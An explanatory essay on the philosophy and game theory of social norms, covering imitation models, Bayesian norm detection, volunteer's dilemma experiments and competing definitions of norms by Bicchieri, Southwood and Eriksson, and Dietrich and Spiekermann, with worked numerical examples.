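In models by Brian Skyrms and the philosopher Jason Alexander, people interact only with those near them and follow simple rules, such as copying whoever does best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits them with distinguishing the people someone interacts with from the people whose success that person can see. Today's media, for example, let people see the behaviour of many others they will never meet.

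This distinction can change which convention wins. When twelve hunters in a circle chose best replies to their neighbours, hare spread from any two adjacent hare hunters. Suppose instead that they copy whoever earns most among those they can see, and that three adjacent hunters start with stag while the rest hunt hare. The middle stag hunter gets 4 with each neighbour, or 8 in total. The two on either side get 4 each, and every hare hunter gets 6. If people see only their immediate neighbours, nothing changes, because the only stag hunter that each of the nearest hare hunters sees earns 4. If people see two places in each direction, the nearest hare hunters also see the one who earns 8 and switch to stag, and after five rounds all twelve are hunting stag.

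Cooperation can spread in the same way even in a prisoner's dilemma. If exploiting a cooperator yields 4.5 instead of 5, a group of three adjacent cooperators grows to eleven after four rounds, then varies between seven and eleven. Each cooperator would earn more by defecting, but these people copy whoever does well without working out why.

Cooperation therefore arises in models of this kind without punishment or long memories. The modeller specifies the network, the strategies and the copying rule. The imitators have no opinion about what others should do, and would stop cooperating as soon as they saw a defector doing better.

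### Finding a rule that was not there

Muldoon, Lisciandra and Hartmann (2014), in *Why are there descriptive norms?*, ask why people follow rules that solve no problem at all, such as fashions in colour. Their agents begin with a probability q that some behaviour is a norm, and revise it after watching others. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

q / [q + (1 − q)L],

where L is the probability of what they saw if there is no norm, divided by its probability if there is one.

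Suppose q is 0.1, and people wear brown 80% of the time if wearing brown is a norm and 40% of the time if it isn't. Someone who sees four people in a row wearing brown has an L of (0.4/0.8)⁴, or 1/16, and so becomes 64% confident that there is a norm. Without a norm, four people in a row would wear brown about one time in 40. If the observer now wears brown too, the next person sees five people in brown and becomes 78% confident.

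If four people happen to make the same choice and a fifth follows them, the fifth choice adds no new evidence of a norm. But agents in the model by Muldoon and colleagues treat each person's choice as independent evidence, so they can count the same coincidence repeatedly. Their belief that a norm exists then becomes true because they act on it.

Norms do not always emerge. *On the emergence of descriptive norms* (Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues, 2014) takes the standing ovation as its simplest case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that norms emerged only rarely in one version of such a model.

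The Bayesian model derives a shared behaviour, and people's belief that it is shared, by assuming that people look for regularities and imitate those they find. By design, it excludes beliefs about what others think one ought to do. Yet Muldoon and colleagues cite experiments in which children as young as two detected a regularity, imitated it and complained when somebody departed from it. The model accounts for the imitation but does not explain why the children complained.

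### Letting people say what is right

Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, come closer to obligation by letting players state what they think is right as well as act. In one of their games, snow blocks a driveway that two neighbours share. Clearing it is worth b to each and costs c in total, which they split if both dig. A player's utility is

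(1 − ψ) × material payoff + ψ × norm utility,

where ψ is the weight given to norms. People get norm utility from expressing beliefs that match what others say or do, and from acting on the beliefs they express.

With b = 1/2 and c = 1/3, neighbours who care only about material payoffs each dig half the time. If ψ is 0.2 and people value conformity and consistency equally, the paper's formulas give two stable states for the same driveway, with opposite opinions about what is right. In one, everyone says that people should dig, and digs 87.5% of the time. In the other, everyone says that they shouldn't, and digs 12.5% of the time.

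Zimmaro and colleagues also let the weights change as people copy others with higher utility. Some populations then split into groups that differed in how much they cooperated, what they believed and how much they valued conformity. Raising the cost of cooperating could bring people's actions closer to widely held beliefs and also divide the population into such groups.

The model derives which opinion prevails and how much weight people give it, but it assumes from the start that people find it rewarding to agree with others and to practise what they preach. People copy those with higher utility, which includes the satisfaction of conforming. Someone who is poorer but has a clear conscience can therefore count as a success, which may be realistic.

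### When a convention gains normative force

In a volunteer's dilemma, one person can benefit a whole group by acting, but each member would prefer somebody else to do it. Suppose that each of three people gets 9 if anyone volunteers, and that each volunteer loses 4. If exactly one person volunteers, nobody gains by changing strategy alone, since the volunteer would drop from 5 to 0 and each of the others from 9 to 5. There are three such equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, and the payoffs give no reason to choose one over another. There is also an equilibrium in which each person volunteers at random one-third of the time. Nobody then volunteers in about 30% of rounds, and each person averages 5.

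Taking turns would give each player an average of 7.67. Przepiorka (2021) reports that people who play the game repeatedly come to take turns when they all face the same cost. When one member can volunteer at a lower cost than the others, that person tends to volunteer every time.

In *How Norms Emerge from Conventions (and Change)*, Przepiorka, Szekely and colleagues (2022) tested whether people come to regard such regularities as obligatory. They tracked behaviour and measured how far participants approved or disapproved of what others did. They also asked participants what they thought one ought to do and what they believed others thought one ought to do. Bicchieri calls these beliefs about others' opinions normative expectations, and most of the models above leave them out.

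Conventions gained normative force even in the short time a laboratory experiment lasts. That force made them resistant to change when the researchers altered the economic incentives, especially if the conventions gave people equal outcomes and the change in incentives was fairly small.

A change to the example above shows why equality might matter. Suppose one member's cost falls from 4 to 1. The group's total cost would be lowest if that person volunteered every time. Compared with taking turns, the other two members' average payoff would rise from 7.67 to 9, but the volunteer's would fall from 8.67 to 8. People who have come to see turn-taking as fair might refuse to place the whole burden on one person.

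Persistence alone would be weak evidence of obligation. Turn-taking is still an equilibrium after the cost falls, because a person who skipped a turn would leave everyone with nothing. People might also continue out of habit, but habit does not readily explain why egalitarian conventions were more resistant to change than others. Przepiorka and colleagues attribute this difference to normative force, and the measured beliefs and disapproval also support their interpretation.

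In this experiment, the behaviour came before the sense that it was right. That order fits an objection that *Take One for the Team!* (2016) raises against theories that focus on sanctions, which is that people can enforce a behaviour only if it already exists. However, volunteering is a best reply when nobody else will volunteer. The experiment therefore helps explain how a convention becomes a norm, but not how people begin to follow a rule that each would do better to break.

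### Accountability

Lewis thought that every convention is also a norm, because if others expect me to follow a convention and want me to, they will tend to think badly of me when I don't. Southwood and Eriksson disagree, using the example of friends who have lunch every Friday at noon at Imelda's Inn. Each wants to be where the others are, and another place or time would have suited them just as well, so the lunch is a convention. But they loathe obligations, and they enjoy the lunch only because nobody has to come and nobody criticises those who stay away. If they came to accept a rule requiring attendance, the convention would end.

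Southwood and Eriksson take a norm to be a principle that a significant proportion of a group accepts, where this acceptance is common knowledge. They follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that chess players move the queen in the same way and also treat that way as a standard, criticise anyone who departs from it and regard such criticism as legitimate.

A convention disappears if people stop following it, but Southwood and Eriksson argue that a norm can survive widespread violation. In their imagined example, Moldovans accept a rule against urinating in public swimming pools, feel guilty about breaking it and are shocked to catch anyone else doing so, yet most of them break it in secret. They may even justify the rule partly by the false belief that people generally obey it.

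The third difference is that people follow a convention because they want to, provided that others do, whereas they can accept a norm without wanting to follow it. Everyone on an Australian beach, for example, might accept that one must not go naked and still have an overwhelming desire to go naked.

Equilibrium theorists can accept the lunch example. Bicchieri also holds that empirical expectations are enough for a convention, and she would not call the lunch a social norm.

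They can also explain what happens in the pool. Nobody can see who breaks the rule, so swimmers who break it go unpunished and the others go on believing, wrongly, that everyone obeys. Bicchieri and Chavez found similar norm evasion when responders could not tell how a proposer had chosen. But the swimmers prefer to break the rule whatever others do, even after allowing for others' disapproval, so they lack the conditional preference that Bicchieri's definition requires. The two accounts do disagree about this case. Her definition is more useful for predicting who will comply, and theirs for explaining why the swimmers condemn one another.

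The beach is a weaker example. In the game theorist's sense of "prefer", someone who longs to go naked but stays dressed to avoid disapproval prefers, on balance, to stay dressed. Southwood and Eriksson reasonably deny that desiring something is the same as being disposed to do it, but that does not count against a theory that uses preferences only to represent choices.

They conclude that conventions serve to coordinate people, while norms serve mainly to make people accountable to one another. A norm gives people a recognised right to make demands of each other, as when colleagues expect one another to wash their own coffee cups. People have reason to want such a right when they cannot rely on others to consider their interests. It also lets them express shared values, as mourners do by wearing black.

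This is a good explanation of the criticism and guilt that the models of behaviour omit, but it does not explain how people who had never held each other to account could begin to do so. Southwood and Eriksson recognise the danger of confusing a norm's function with its origin, but do not pursue the question. An equilibrium theorist could add criticism and apology to a game as moves and ask when people would make them. That could explain why someone apologises, but not why they think they owe an apology.

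### Norms of coordination

The political theorist Gerry Mackie has replied that such a sharp division fails, and that there are norms of coordination as well as norms of cooperation. Driving seems a clear case, because drivers have a selfish reason to keep to the usual side and also condemn those who don't.

Southwood and Eriksson can accept this, since they allow that a convention and a norm often support the same behaviour. They claim that neither guarantees the other. Drivers could keep driving on the left even if they all stopped believing in obligations. Mackie's point is stronger as a description of actual rules than as an objection to their claim about concepts.

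Equilibrium theorists can accept both points and calculate what the obligation adds. In the driving game, keeping left is the better choice when more than half of other drivers do it. If guilt or disapproval lowers the payoff from keeping right by 0.4, keeping left is better when more than 30% of others do it. The convention can then survive more mistakes and doubts, which fits Southwood and Eriksson's suggestion that accountability keeps people's motives steady. The same loss would also make a bad convention harder to leave.

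They also suggest several ways in which a convention could become a norm:

- Once everyone keeps left, driving on the right endangers others, so an existing norm against endangering people applies to it.
- People who regularly take part in a practice may signal that they consent to others' expecting it of them.
- Others come to rely on the practice and would lose if it stopped, which gives them an interest in having a say.
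- People may come to regard a practice such as passing the port to the left as correct simply because it is familiar.

The first of these extends an older norm to a new case, so it cannot explain where norms began. Consent has a similar limitation, because it creates an obligation only among people who already think consent is binding. Familiarity requires no earlier norm, and the laboratory conventions of Przepiorka and colleagues show that the change can be quick. But people also get used to many regularities without ever regarding them as obligatory.

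### Norms made by communication

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026), in *What are social norms?*, argue that social norms exist because people make them, not because people hold certain attitudes. Similarly, a promise exists because somebody made it, whatever the two parties now think, and a law exists because legislators voted for it. On the paper's basic account, a group has a norm when enough members have communicated to enough others that they want some behaviour to be obligatory.

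The communication can be wordless. On the escalators of the London Underground, people are supposed to stand on the right and walk on the left. Passengers tut at anyone who blocks the way, say "excuse me" sharply or stand uncomfortably close. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, they thereby express the majority's view and so create or renew the norm, without needing to be a close-knit group.

A norm also needs renewing. Suppose pub regulars who meet for darts every Tuesday have made attendance obligatory by criticising anyone who doesn't come. If they stop criticising for long enough, they communicate by their silence that they no longer care, and the norm disappears.

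Dietrich and Spiekermann describe how a convention on a public staircase could become a norm. At first people walk anywhere and collide. Then more of them start to keep left and push past those in the way, until everyone expects this and it becomes a convention. The pushing initially expresses only aggression. Later, people come to understand it as a message that everyone should keep left. If enough of them send and receive that message, they have a norm, even if their behaviour hasn't changed.

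To separate communication from attitudes, they imagine a group whose members all dream, independently, that the others expect some behaviour of them. On waking, they believe the dream, form the same expectation of others and start to conform. Dietrich and Spiekermann deny that this group has a norm, because its members have not interacted. Conversely, if villagers fake their support for a mafia boss's order to paint their doors blue, and do so convincingly, the basic account implies that they have created a norm that almost nobody wants. Applied to these examples, the three definitions of a social norm give different answers:

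| Is there a social norm? | Bicchieri | Southwood and Eriksson | Dietrich and Spiekermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends meet for lunch but reject any obligation | No | No | No |
| Swimmers accept and publicly support a rule that they would break whatever others did | No | Yes | Yes |
| People conform because of matching dreams | Yes, if they prefer to conform | Perhaps not, since a lucky belief is not knowledge | No |
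| Villagers convincingly fake support for blue doors | Yes, if they prefer to conform | No | Yes |

An equilibrium theorist would reply that the dreamers will behave exactly like a group that reached the same beliefs by talking. They will then see one another conforming and perhaps approving, which may amount to the communication that Dietrich and Spiekermann require. The dispute may therefore concern only the first morning, before they have seen one another act. For the equilibrium theorist, communication matters because it changes many people's expectations at once and lets them know that others' expectations have changed too.

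That is still valuable, because equilibrium models usually take those expectations as given. The communication account explains how a group could create a particular obligation, even suddenly. But its members must already be able to want something to be obligatory and to recognise that others want it too. A passenger who hears a tut has to take it as a demand and not merely as a sign of bad temper. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that a practice may communicate support only because a convention already exists. The models of evolving signals described earlier could explain why passengers respond to a tut by moving aside, but not why they think they were wrong.

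Dietrich and Spiekermann also separate the existence of a norm from the question of whether it gives anyone a real reason to obey. They suggest that a norm might give such a reason if the group made it autonomously, through an exchange of publicly acceptable reasons or by unanimous consent. A norm that people support only because of brainwashing could exist without binding anyone. Equilibrium theorists have no rival answer, since they study what people do and believe they ought to do.

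### What utility leaves out

Lahno argues that rational choice theory needs substantial additions to account for obligation. A rational player considers only the future consequences of each choice, but someone who made a promise yesterday may think that having promised is itself a reason to keep it today. In a standard model, the promise is cheap talk unless it changes what will happen next or what the players want. Duties and rights fit poorly into such a model because they are not preferences about consequences, factual beliefs, or physical limits on what people can do.

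One reply is that the theory was never meant to describe how people reason. Lahno agrees that people may regard a norm as binding regardless of their own interests and still do what maximises their utility. Equilibrium analysis rules out only that such reasoning will prevail if the norm continually requires people to do worse than they could.

Bicchieri's utility function represents a sense of obligation and a fear of gossip in the same way, but a game theorist can sometimes separate such motives by changing what others can see. Let G be the guilt a person feels about breaking a rule, D the loss from other people's disapproval and m the probability that they find out. The person complies if

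G + mD ≥ the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose the gain from breaking the norm is 2. Anna has a G of 2.5 and does not care about disapproval, while Ben feels no guilt and has a D of 2.5. Both comply in public. In private, only Anna does, because Ben complies only if he thinks he is at least 80% likely to be found out. Many proposers in the ultimatum game with the hidden coin seem to have been more like Ben.

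Even so, G measures how much Anna minds breaking the rule, but not why she minds. An irrational dread of the act might give her the same G, but it would give her no reason to blame others who break the rule or to accept their criticism when she does. Researchers can detect that difference by asking people what they approve of and what they think others ought to do, as Przepiorka and colleagues did. Including the answers in a utility function would still not explain why people judge one another.

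Lahno concludes that the behavioural sciences must explain the motive. Game theorists can then work out which rules could last among people who have it, and how those people would respond if the gain from breaking a rule increased. However, researchers disagree about the psychology. Some think people inherit mental capacities specifically for learning and enforcing norms, while others doubt that such specialised capacities are necessary.
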